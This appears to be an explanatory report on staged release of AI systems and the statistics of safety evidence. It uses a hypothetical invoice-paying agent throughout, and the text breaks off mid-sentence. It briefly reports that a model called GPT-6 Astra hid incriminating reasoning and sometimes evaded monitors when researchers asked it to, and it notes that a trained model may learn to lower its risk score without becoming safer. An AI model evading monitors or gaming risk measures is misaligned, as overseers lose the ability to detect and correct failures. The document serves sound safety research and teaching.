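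One of those supports, monitoring, had become weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI had found that Astra behaved better overall, but a developer that widens access quickly needs its monitors most when the model misbehaves.

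### Setting the size of the next step

After choosing which dimension to widen, a developer still has to decide how far. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, offer an algorithm for software companies that try a new version on a growing share of their users. The company supplies:

- a budget, B, which is the largest total loss it will accept over the whole release
- a tolerance, δ, which is the highest acceptable chance of exceeding that budget
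- a starting estimate of how users will fare with the old and new versions, and how uncertain that estimate is

At each stage, the company runs an A/B test, and the algorithm revises its estimate for each version:

new estimate = (μ₀/σ₀² + S/σ²) / (1/σ₀² + M/σ²)

Here μ₀ is the starting estimate and σ₀ is its uncertainty. S is the sum of the results so far from M users of that version, and σ measures how much results vary between users. As M grows, the new estimate moves from μ₀ toward the average result.

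The algorithm then finds the largest number of users, up to half of the total, for which:

P(total loss after the next stage exceeds B) ≤ Δ

Δ is the part of the tolerance assigned to that stage. If the tolerance δ is split evenly across T stages, Δ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T). If releasing the new version to even a small group would be too risky, nobody gets it.

A simplified version works for the invoice agent. Suppose the firm sets a budget of $20,000 for losses to forgers over five monthly stages, with a 5 per cent tolerance, or about 1 per cent per stage. It expects the agent to add $10 a month to each business's losses, with a standard deviation of $20 for its uncertainty about that average. Losses vary between businesses with a standard deviation of $100. The rule allows 344 businesses in the first month. The size of the second month depends on what happens to them:

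| Average loss per business in month one | Revised estimate | Budget left | Businesses allowed in month two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $6.27 | $17,936 | About 870 |
| $20 | $19.32 | $13,120 | About 360 |
| $40 | $37.97 | $6,240 | About 95 |

So the same rule widens the release after a good month, keeps it about the same size after a mediocre one, and narrows it after a bad one.

In simulations with a 5 per cent tolerance, the algorithm exceeded its budget about 1.2 per cent of the time, even when a few results were extreme. Li and colleagues also compared it with a six-stage release at LinkedIn, using simulated users based on the company's summary figures. When the algorithm saved part of the budget for later stages, it recommended roughly the same schedule that LinkedIn's staff had chosen. Saving part of the budget helps when early versions have faults that the developer expects to repair.

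The algorithm failed when the new version's effects grew worse at every stage, because it used earlier stages to assess each new one. Forgers who adapt to the agent could produce this pattern. The method also assumes that one user's results do not depend on how many others have the product, which is false if a larger service attracts more criminals.

Rare losses cause another problem, because a month can pass without one. At 40 bills each, 344 businesses would receive 13,760 bills in a month. If one payment in 10,000 went to a forger, there would be a 25 per cent chance of no forged payments that month. If none occurred, the rule would allow about 1,400 businesses, although the agent was no safer than before.

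The budget also covers only the outcome the company measures, and that measure can be misleading, as users' approval was with the GPT-4o update. The algorithm is best suited to frequent, modest losses that the company can count and repay. It is unsuitable for harms that are unacceptable even once.

### Early users who are unlike later ones

Software companies often choose the first users of an update at random, so that they are representative of all users. Anthropic and OpenAI could not do this with their most capable hacking models, because a random draw might have included an attacker. They chose expert defenders, whose experience is little help in predicting how amateurs or criminals will use a public version.

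Even harmless differences between early and later customers can affect losses. Suppose the invoice firm's first customers are enthusiasts who catch 80 per cent of the forged bills that the agent misses, while later customers catch only 40 per cent. The share of missed forgeries that get through rises from 20 to 60 per cent, so losses triple without any change in the agent or the forgers. Stage 3 of the firm's plan should therefore draw businesses at random from the waiting list instead of admitting the keenest ones. It could also draw separately from bakeries, hardware shops and accountants, so that each group is represented.

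*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests letting a neutral board choose who gets early access. The board could look for a wider range of uses than the developer would think of, and outside auditors would have less reason to fear that publishing unflattering results would end their access. But the board would still have to deny likely attackers access to a dangerous model, so even a broader sample of early users would not be representative.

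### Who gains from early access

Anthropic restricted early access to Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, but in choosing the defenders it also chose which businesses would benefit. A company with access could repair its own software while a competitor waited. JPMorganChase, for example, was the only bank among the eleven outside launch partners that Anthropic named.

The objection is stronger when the choice is secret. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the government was deciding "company by company" who could use GPT-5.6 Sol. In August the administration and the leading developers agreed on a framework for reviewing models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The administration did not plan to publish it, so the public would not know the thresholds or the trusted partners. The framework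 appeared to leave out models with public weights. That might spare their makers a delay, but some feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked government-approved.

Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the 30-day review could delay access to new capabilities for businesses that use AI but don't develop it.

A developer can reduce the unfairness by publishing its criteria, accepting applications and setting a date to review the restriction. Anthropic did part of this in October, when it let security teams apply for one of three levels of access. A developer can't remove the advantage entirely without removing the head start. The invoice agent doesn't raise this conflict, so the firm can admit competing bakeries by lottery.

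### Rivals who release during the wait

Anthropic's head start was short. On 26 June, eighty days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of developing software attacks. Sol's release was also restricted at first, but the model became publicly available within weeks.

Leaks, like rivals, can stop a developer from choosing when to take the least reversible step in its plan. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

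Both examples support using a restricted stage for work that stays useful after the restriction fails. A delay that only keeps a capability scarce does little good once someone else supplies it. The flaws that Mythos Preview's partners repaired will stay repaired no matter which company releases a hacking model next. GPT-2's delay gave researchers time to study detectors, though the detectors were not accurate enough to rely on.

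A competitor's release may resolve some of the developer's questions or reduce the harm that another release would add, but it does not show that the developer's safeguards work. If a competitor launched an invoice agent during stage 2, the firm could study the forgeries that the competitor's customers received and test its own agent against them. Before admitting the next 450 businesses, it would still have to find out whether the business owners using its agent notice a planted error.

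## What a stage without incidents proves

Suppose the 50 businesses in an early stage put 6,000 bills through the invoice agent in three months, and no money goes to a forger. This is some evidence that the agent is ready for 500 businesses, and a short calculation gives a rough idea of how strong it is. The evidence is usually weaker than people expect, particularly when the failures that matter are rare.

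### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that any one payment goes to a forger, and assume for now that the payments are independent of each other. The chance that *n* payments in a row all go to the right place is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

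p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 6,000 clean payments, the firm can say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than one payment in 2,000 goes to a forger. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that this kind of confidence means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. This is different from a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below the bound, because calculating that probability requires a starting estimate of the rate.

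The firm earlier set itself a limit of one forged payment in 100,000. An agent with ten times that rate would still have a 55 per cent chance of going three months without a forged payment. To show by counting that the agent meets the limit, the firm would need 300,000 payments with none forged. That would take twelve and a half years with 50 businesses, or 15 months with 500.

The record is still useful after a failure. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and a second raises it to about 6.3/n. All these bounds assume that the firm set the length of the stage in advance.

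They also assume independence, which is doubtful here. If a forger finds a trick that works on one bakery, it will probably work on the others. In that case the effective sample is 50 customers rather than 6,000 payments, and by the rule of three up to 6 per cent of customers could be vulnerable.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews decisions after they are made. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

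If each patient receives one prescription and the physicians find no errors, the rule of three gives these bounds:

| Clean record | Highest error rate, with 95% confidence | Errors at that rate in 100,000 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients | 3% | 3,000 |
| 500 patients | 0.6% | 600 |
| 500 patients, if physicians catch only half of all errors | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 30,000 patients | 0.01% | 10 |

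The true rate could be far below these limits. But a system that made one error in 1,000 prescriptions would have a 61 per cent chance of reaching the 500th patient without an error, and would then make about 100 errors in 100,000 prescriptions. Whether even 600 errors would be too many depends on how serious they are. Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which reduces the harm its errors can do. The same limit would be alarming for a system that prescribed heart drugs.

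The third row shows why the quality of the review matters. If physicians catch a share *d* of the errors, the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3/(d × n)

The share d may vary between kinds of error. A physician who works from the same answers as the AI system can't notice an allergy that the patient forgot to mention. For errors like that, d is close to zero, and a clean record is almost no evidence of safety. The people running the pilot also have to decide what counts as an error. If a physician corrects a prescription before approving it and nobody records the correction, the clean record describes the AI and the physician working together.

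Test drivers in self-driving cars raise the same difficulty. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that these drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes miss a danger that, by luck, causes no harm. They may also become less ready to step in as the car improves. Fewer interventions could therefore mean a safer car or a less attentive driver. A physician who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may likewise read the next ten less carefully.

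A developer can measure d by adding known errors to the review queue, with a safeguard to keep them from patients. If physicians caught 40 out of 50 planted errors, d would be about 0.8, and the bound at the 500th patient would rise from 0.6 to 0.75 per cent. The later weekly checks could tighten the bound if the prescriptions were sampled at random. If reviewers checked 50 prescriptions a week for a year and found no errors, the error rate would be below about 0.12 per cent, assuming they would have caught every error in the sample.

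### Failures too rare to count

For some failures, even one in 100,000 is far too many. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Given the American death rate in 2013, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini recount in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing this test, so a developer would need much safer cars to have a good chance of passing.

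In *Validation of ultra-high dependability for software-based systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described the general problem that some requirements are so strict that a system could fall well short of them and still pass any test its developer could feasibly run. Aviation rules, for example, in effect allow no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. A system a hundred times worse than the rules allow would have a 99 per cent chance of passing a test of 100,000 hours.

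Bishop and colleagues explain that Western aviation authorities require developers to follow demanding design and checking practices, rather than prove statistically that software meets the target. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for good practice and independent evidence, including statistical tests, but usually for systems with less extreme targets. Many established methods for checking ordinary software do not work on machine-learning systems, so their developers have fewer alternatives to statistical proof.

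### Counting what the developer already knew

A developer may need fewer trials if it can use what it knew beforehand. In Bayesian statistics, the analyst gives each possible failure rate a starting probability, together called the prior, and revises these probabilities as results arrive. When there are few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and the analyst may have chosen its exact shape only to make the mathematics easy.

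Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this problem. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) sets out an early version. The analyst states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to self-driving cars, the analyst has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious goal, ε. The question is whether the rate is below a more lenient limit, p. After n clean trials, the analyst's confidence that it is below p should be at least:

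θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

This assumes that if the system's failure rate is above p, it is only just above p. A system with a much higher rate would probably have failed already, so one just above p is the hardest to rule out.

The number of clean miles needed depends heavily on the prior. An analyst who starts out 90 per cent confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million clean miles to become 95 per cent confident that it is at least as safe as they are. If the analyst's initial confidence is only 10 per cent, the requirement rises to 476 million miles, compared with 275 million under the simpler method.

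The invoice firm could use the same formula. If it were 90 per cent confident that the agent pays no more than one forged bill in a million, it would need about 83,000 clean payments to show that the rate is below one in 100,000. At 50 per cent confidence, it would need about 327,000. The firm would have to justify its confidence with evidence from outside the trial, such as its tests with fake bills and the past reliability of similar tests. No number of clean payments would support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, because the firm has stated no belief about lower rates.

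Doubt about the earlier evidence accounts for most of the risk at the start of a release. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a system with a claimed failure rate of at most one in a billion. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the claim is wrong, and the rate could then be as high as one in 1,000, the risk on the next use could be as high as:

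0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Strengthening the claim to one in ten billion would barely lower it, so the developer would do better to look for mistakes in the argument behind the claim. Operating without incidents also helps, but slowly. Someone who is 80 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 100,000 must see about 1,000 uses without an incident before they can put the risk on the next use at one in 10,000.

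### Bootstrapping confidence

A developer cannot show that a system is safe without wide use, and it should not allow wide use until it has shown that the system is safe. Bishop and colleagues suggest instead estimating how likely the system is to get through the next limited period without an accident. Earlier evidence can justify a small first exposure. If that goes well, the longer record can justify a larger one. They call this process "bootstrapping" confidence.

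*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* described the same reasoning for new aircraft in 2014. An aircraft type may make hundreds of millions of flights, but perhaps only a thousand before certification. Regulators initially need confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly during the first six months. Flights in those months then provide evidence for a larger fleet in the next six.

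For the calculation, let P be the probability, before release, that a system has no dangerous fault at all. If it does have a fault, let *x* be the chance that it would have survived the record so far. It would then have a chance of x^k of surviving a further period with *k* times as many uses. The probability that the system gets through that period is:

[P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

Nobody knows x, so the cautious analyst uses whichever value gives the lowest answer.

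Few people would believe that a large AI model has no faults, but a simple safeguard around it may be different. Suppose a short program, separate from the invoice agent's model, blocks every payment above the cap. After careful checking, the firm is 90 per cent confident that this program has no fault. In the first 6,000 payments, nothing gets past it. If the next stage contains five times as many payments, the formula is lowest when x is about 0.69:

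(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69⁶) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69) ≈ 0.94

The firm can therefore process another 30,000 payments, six weeks of bills for 500 businesses, with a risk of about 6 per cent that one exceeds the cap. If none does, the record grows to 36,000 payments, and the firm can apply the same calculation to the next 180,000. These would last nine months with 500 businesses, but less than four weeks with 5,000. The total risk over all the stages never exceeds the original 10 per cent, because a program without a fault will never let a payment exceed the cap.

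Bishop and colleagues calculate how much prior confidence a developer needs for steps of different sizes:

| Next period, compared with the record so far | Prior confidence needed for a 95% chance of no accident | Prior confidence needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth as much use | 50% | 86% |
| The same amount of use | 82% | 96% |
| Five times as much use | 92% | 98% |
| A hundred times as much use | 95% | 99% |

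The bottom row shows that the case for a very large step depends almost entirely on what the developer believed before release. The clean record provides much more of the support for a small step.

The calculation can also help set the pace of a release. In one example, a company runs five self-driving vehicles without an accident for two years, then starts adding ten a month. That record would cover several more years with five vehicles, but only ten months with the growing fleet. If the company instead adds three a month for the first year, the period covered never falls below about 15 months.

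This form of the argument fails after a single accident, because a system without faults could not have caused one. The method therefore suits simple safeguards, and perhaps the first weeks of a more complex system whose failures should be extremely rare. The agent will certainly miss some forgeries, so the method is unsuitable for assessing its ability to spot them.

### When evidence survives a change

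All of these calculations assume that the next stage resembles the last. AI developers often break this assumption by updating the model or admitting new kinds of customer.

Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has met its target with 69 million clean miles and then receives new software. If the analyst is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and the car needs no more. If the analyst is 99 per cent confident, the car needs about 19 million more clean miles. At 80 per cent, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. The number is so high because the analyst had strong evidence that the old version met an ambitious target, but is only fairly confident that the new version is no worse.

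*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) considers a hypothetical car that has driven through the winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. Difficult situations make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving, so the analyst is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. For a car with 200 clean summer scenarios, the winter record raises confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 from 84 to 90 per cent. Further winter driving adds little. The method covers only changes of setting, so a developer could not use it as it stands to carry evidence from one model to the next.

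*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) limits its results to the time between major updates or changes of environment. Even within that time, if the analyst doubts that the trials are independent, confidence rises at first and then falls as the clean record grows, because a long run without incidents might mean only that conditions have stayed easy. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) also examines doubts about independence.

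Salako and Muhammad also find that developers need to record what kind of failure occurred. The invoice agent, for example, can refuse a real bill or pay a forged one. An analysis that lumps different failures together may underestimate how much operation without failures is needed to restore confidence after one of them. In one of the paper's examples, the underestimate is by a factor of about 1,000.

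If the invoice firm replaces the model but keeps the program that enforces the cap, that program's record is still relevant, although the new model may send it requests it has never handled. The record of spotting forgeries is evidence about the old model. To reuse any of it, the firm needs a reason to believe the new model is no worse, such as the results of testing both models on the same fake bills. If the firm keeps the model but admits accountants, it can check whether their clients' bills come from unfamiliar suppliers more often than the bakeries' bills do.

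### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Counting failures ignores near misses. A language model that refuses a dangerous request may have been almost certain to refuse, or it may comply once in every 200 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference in probability to forecast what will happen in a release much larger than the test.

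They first estimate each query's elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that a reply to it will show the unwanted behaviour. They can do this by sampling many replies, or more cheaply by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text. They then convert each probability to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

If S is the share of queries that score above ψ, then among the highest scores the relationship is often close to a straight line:

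ln S = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. For a release with n queries, they read off the score that one query in n should exceed, then convert it back to a probability.

Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst query in a hundred produces a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst in a thousand does so once in 1,000. If p is the probability of a harmful reply, −ln p shrinks by a quarter between these two points. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the worst query in 100,000 should produce a harmful reply about once in 50 attempts, even though the test might not have produced any.

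Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and the base versions of both. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of test and release sizes, 72 per cent were. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

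Harm can come from many low-risk queries together, as well as from the single worst one. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is about 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk and found that it could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a harmful reply.

The paper acknowledges two limits that matter for a staged release: the test queries came from the same source as the simulated release, and the attackers did not change their methods in response to the model. The largest simulated release was also only about a thousand times the size of the test, because checking forecasts for billions of queries would have cost too much.

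Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast, however, was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

They show that this can happen when a released model receives a rare kind of input that was missing from the test. If a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no method that uses only the common inputs can forecast the behaviour on rare ones. They propose training the model so that its failures follow the line more closely. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. But they tested models much smaller than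 the leading ones, and warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

Researchers can also make rare failures more common during testing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that creates an unsafe version of a model, samples its replies, and weights each reply to correct for how much less likely the original model is to produce it. This can estimate very small probabilities from fewer samples. Schwarzer and Niekum caution that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous. The method estimates the risk for a given query, so the developer still has to know which queries to test.

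The consequences of error are uneven. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that an estimate that is too low can hide a real failure, while one that is too high can waste auditors' effort. Given the results on real prompts, a high forecast is a good reason to hold a release, but a low one is only a weak reason to widen it. Jones and colleagues also suggest repeating the forecast during a release. The developer could then include new kinds of query as they appear, and might see the risk rising before the first failure.

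### Harms that a clean count misses

Some harms come to light only after a stage has ended. Suppose an unpaid flour mill waits 60 days before it complains. At the end of the three-month stage, only about 2,000 of the 6,000 payments are old enough for the firm to know that they arrived. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about one forged payment in 670, rather than one in 2,000.

Other harms are too small or too widely spread to count as incidents. If the agent paid every bill a week early, each bakery would lose a little interest and probably never report it. The firm could find this loss by randomly giving the agent to some businesses on its waiting list and comparing their bank balances with those of the others. But it would only think to look if it already suspected a cash flow problem.

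A third group of harms goes undetected because someone, or the system itself, conceals them. A careful forger might take small sums in the name of a familiar supplier. A capable model might evade its monitors, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did when researchers told it to. In both cases reviewers are least likely to catch the failures that matter most, so using an average d will make the record look better than it is. The firm can partly correct for this by choosing payments at random and asking the suppliers whether the money arrived.

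Adaptive attackers complicate these calculations the most because they choose when to attack. Forgers might ignore the agent while it has 50 customers, study it once it has 500, and use the same trick on all of them in one weekend. Three months without incidents would therefore reflect both the agent's resistance to forgery and a lack of attempts. The firm can pay skilled people enough to make attacking the agent worth their effort, but they may not think of the trick that forgers eventually use, so the firm also needs to limit the losses from a successful one. Under the release plan, a trick that worked on all 500 businesses could take $1 million in a month. If the firm could not repay that much, it should lower the cap before admitting them, even if the first stage had no incidents.

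## What a safety case needs fixed in advance

By the end of its second stage, the invoice firm has test results from fake bills, a record of real payments and a program that enforces the caps. It must decide whether these together justify admitting 450 more businesses, and a safety case sets out that reasoning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In some industries, an outside body judges the case. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how a manufacturer of self-driving cars submits its safety case to an authority, which decides whether the cars may use public roads.

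### The parts of a safety case

In stage 3, a fraudster whose trick worked on all 500 businesses could still take $1 million in a weekend without exceeding the caps on unapproved payments. Suppose the firm can repay only $80,000. It therefore limits unapproved payments across the whole service to $40,000 a day, slightly more than customers would use if their bills were spread evenly. Each morning it also calls the suppliers named on 20 randomly chosen payments from the previous day and asks whether they sent the bill.

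| Part | In the safety case for stage 3 |
|---|---|
| Claim | A sudden attack on many customers will almost certainly take no more than $80,000, and the firm will repay it |
| Argument | Forgers can take at most $40,000 a day, and the firm will discover the attack and halt unapproved payments by the end of the second day |
| Evidence | Checks of the program that enforces the limit, rehearsals in which staff halted payments within hours, and a bank statement showing the reserve |
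| Conditions | The daily limit stays in place, staff make the calls every day, they halt payments if a supplier denies sending a bill, and nobody spends the reserve |

If forgers took 15 per cent of one day's payments, the 20 calls would have about a 96 per cent chance of reaching at least one affected supplier. A forger who took one payment out of 200 each day would go undetected for ten days on average. The claim therefore covers only sudden attacks, and the firm needs a separate one for slow theft.

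### Conditions about the developer's own conduct

The case for fixing commitments in advance has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A safety claim holds only under the conditions stated with it.
2. Some of those conditions describe what the developer will do later.
3. If the developer remains free to do something else, the claim has no settled content.
4. The developer must therefore commit to that conduct before anyone can judge the claim.

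The first premise follows from the definition of a safety case, which covers a system in a stated context. The second can be seen in the table, where every condition concerns the firm's own behaviour. A fuller list would include conditions the firm can't control, such as banks continuing to accept the agent's payments. Those need signposts because the firm can't guarantee them.

Most of the disagreement will probably be about the third premise. Suppose the firm might raise the daily limit to $400,000 if sales disappoint. An attack could then take $800,000 in two days, and evidence about the lower limit would not show that the higher one was safe. A bank reviewing the safety case could not tell which release it was being asked to accept.

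Forecasting the firm's conduct is a poor substitute for fixing it in advance, even if the firm has kept its limits for six months. The firm chooses its own conduct, often after seeing results, and six easy months are poor evidence of what it will do when a hundred customers threaten to leave. Cooke's example of the cellar shows the same difficulty, because a forecast is a poor guide to something that a person can easily bring about or prevent.

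A commitment can allow terms to change under stated conditions. For example, the firm could promise to halve the $200 cap on each unapproved payment if forgery attempts double. The bank could then work out what the firm would do whether or not attempts doubled, so the claim would still be definite.

Older safety-critical fields offer examples of five kinds of commitment: acceptance criteria, operating limits with hold points, stop rules, analysis plans, and rules for changing the system.

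### Acceptance criteria

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has published how it decides whether its cars are ready for the road. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) treats each decision as an assessment of residual risk, the risk that remains after all precautions. Waymo uses twelve acceptance criteria before deployment and repeats the analysis when circumstances change, such as when it moves to a new type of vehicle (Waymo, 2025).

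Waymo says no single measure can establish whether a car is safe, as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025). Together, its criteria cover whether the car meets its requirements, performs well where and how it will be used, deals with known risks, and has monitoring that can catch new ones.

Other companies also combine measures. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies that work on automated driving, found no universal criterion for moving to the next phase. One participant described phased releases with mileage targets, and another said it was hard to know how much road data is enough. The decisions rested partly on engineering judgement.

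With twelve criteria, a team keen to launch could excuse a poor result on one by pointing to good results on the others. The developer can limit this by stating beforehand which criteria are minimum standards that nothing else can offset. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) sorts hazards partly by their potential severity and by the car's role in the conflict. The invoice firm could similarly set a strict minimum standard for forged bills the agent pays alone, and a looser target for bills it pays a day late.

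The wording of a criterion can matter as much as the number. The firm's first gate requires the agent to stop 95 in 100 fake bills. If it stops exactly 95 of 100 in one test, the true share of fake bills it would stop could plausibly be as low as 90 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the true share is at least 95 per cent, the firm could send 1,000 fake bills and allow no more than 38 misses. If the criterion doesn't specify whether 95 per cent refers to the test result or the true share, the team could choose whichever reading the agent had passed.

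The criteria are also useful after a stage has been approved. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that monitoring shows whether the company's cars are meeting the metrics on which their approval was based. If the invoice agent falls below its 95 per cent threshold in a later stage, the grounds for opening that stage no longer hold.

### Operating limits and hold points

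Nuclear regulators use both operating limits, which apply all the time, and hold points, which stop a project from taking its next step until someone with authority agrees.

A nuclear reactor in the United States must stay within its technical specifications, which include limits on conditions such as temperature and pressure, and a list of the safety equipment that must be working. If equipment on the list fails, the operator has a set time to repair it or take other specified action, and may have to shut the reactor down. The limits come from the plant's safety analysis. When engineers calculate what would happen if a pipe broke, they assume that the reactor was within its limits beforehand. A reactor outside its limits might survive the same accident, but engineers can't rely on that calculation to show that it would.

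The hold points come mainly while a plant is being built and started up. Operators load the fuel, start the chain reaction, run tests at very low power, and then raise the power in steps. American regulators have granted licences that limit a plant to 5 per cent of full power until they give further permission. A reactor that has run only briefly at low power contains far less radioactive material that could escape, so it is safer to discover a faulty valve at this stage.

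The invoice firm's daily limit is an operating limit. The firm could put hold points before the 51st business and before the first payment to an unfamiliar supplier. It should name the person who can release each hold point, and that person's bonus shouldn't depend on the launch.

Waiting at hold points costs money, so the firm should reserve them for steps that are hard to reverse or could cause a new kind of harm. A change to the approval screen might need a hold point because it could affect how many forgeries owners notice, but a redesigned logo doesn't need one.

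### Stop rules

A trial in the Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, tested a combination of two hormones on 16,608 women who had been through the menopause. Half received the hormones and half a placebo, and the trial was due to follow them for an average of eight and a half years. The researchers set boundaries in advance for stopping early, and made those for harm easier to cross than those for benefit. In 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, the breast cancer results crossed the boundary for harm. An overall index also suggested that the risks exceeded the benefits, and an independent monitoring board recommended stopping the trial.

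The difference was small for any one woman, about eight extra cases of invasive breast cancer per 10,000 women treated for a year. Without a boundary, supporters of the treatment could have cited its benefits, such as fewer hip fractures, and asked for another year of data.

A stop rule needs a measure, a threshold, someone to monitor the measure, and an action to take when it crosses the threshold. The invoice firm can calculate in advance how different thresholds would perform. It wants no more than one forged payment in 100,000. The 500 businesses together make 20,000 payments a month, so an agent at that limit would pay an average of 0.2 forged bills a month, and an agent ten times worse would pay two.

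| Halt after this many forged payments in a month | Chance of a halt each month if the agent is at the limit | Chance of a halt each month if it is ten times worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 86% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 59% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 32% |

If the firm chose two, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of halting an acceptable agent during the three months of stage 3, and a 93 per cent chance of halting one ten times worse. It can make this choice without knowing which agent it has. These figures assume that forgeries arrive independently and that the firm finds out about each one promptly, so the firm should also count complaints it hasn't yet confirmed.

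The rule should also specify what happens when nobody is sure. In August 2026, OpenAI described alerts for likely violations of a critical security boundary. Its staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, so they don't need to prove that something is wrong before stopping.

### The analysis plan

A team can sometimes pass a criterion or avoid a stop rule by changing how it counts errors. Suppose the agent pays six forged bills out of 60,000, or one in 10,000. The team might decide that the owners should have caught three of them, and that a fourth belongs to a new type of fraud that the criterion was never meant to cover. Excluding these four lowers the rate to one in 30,000. Each exclusion might be defensible, but by choosing them after seeing the cases, the team can get the answer it wants. An analysis plan fixes the definitions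 and exclusions beforehand, along with the length of the stage and the dates for analysing the results.

The rule of three assumes that the firm set the length of the run in advance. If the firm can restart the count after every failure, even an agent that pays one forged bill in 2,000 will eventually make 6,000 payments in a row without a failure. On average this would take about 38,000 payments, or two months with 500 businesses. A report that mentioned only the final 6,000 would be misleading.

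Checking data repeatedly as it accumulates causes a similar problem. Suppose the firm gives a new approval screen to half of its customers, chosen at random, and compares their losses with everyone else's. It will declare a difference if chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed less than 5 per cent of the time. If the two screens are equally good and the firm checks once, it has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly declaring a difference. If it checks at the end of each of five months and stops as soon as a gap meets this threshold, the chance is about 14 per cent. The statistician Peter Armitage and colleagues published this calculation in 1969.

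Five separate experiments would have given a higher figure:

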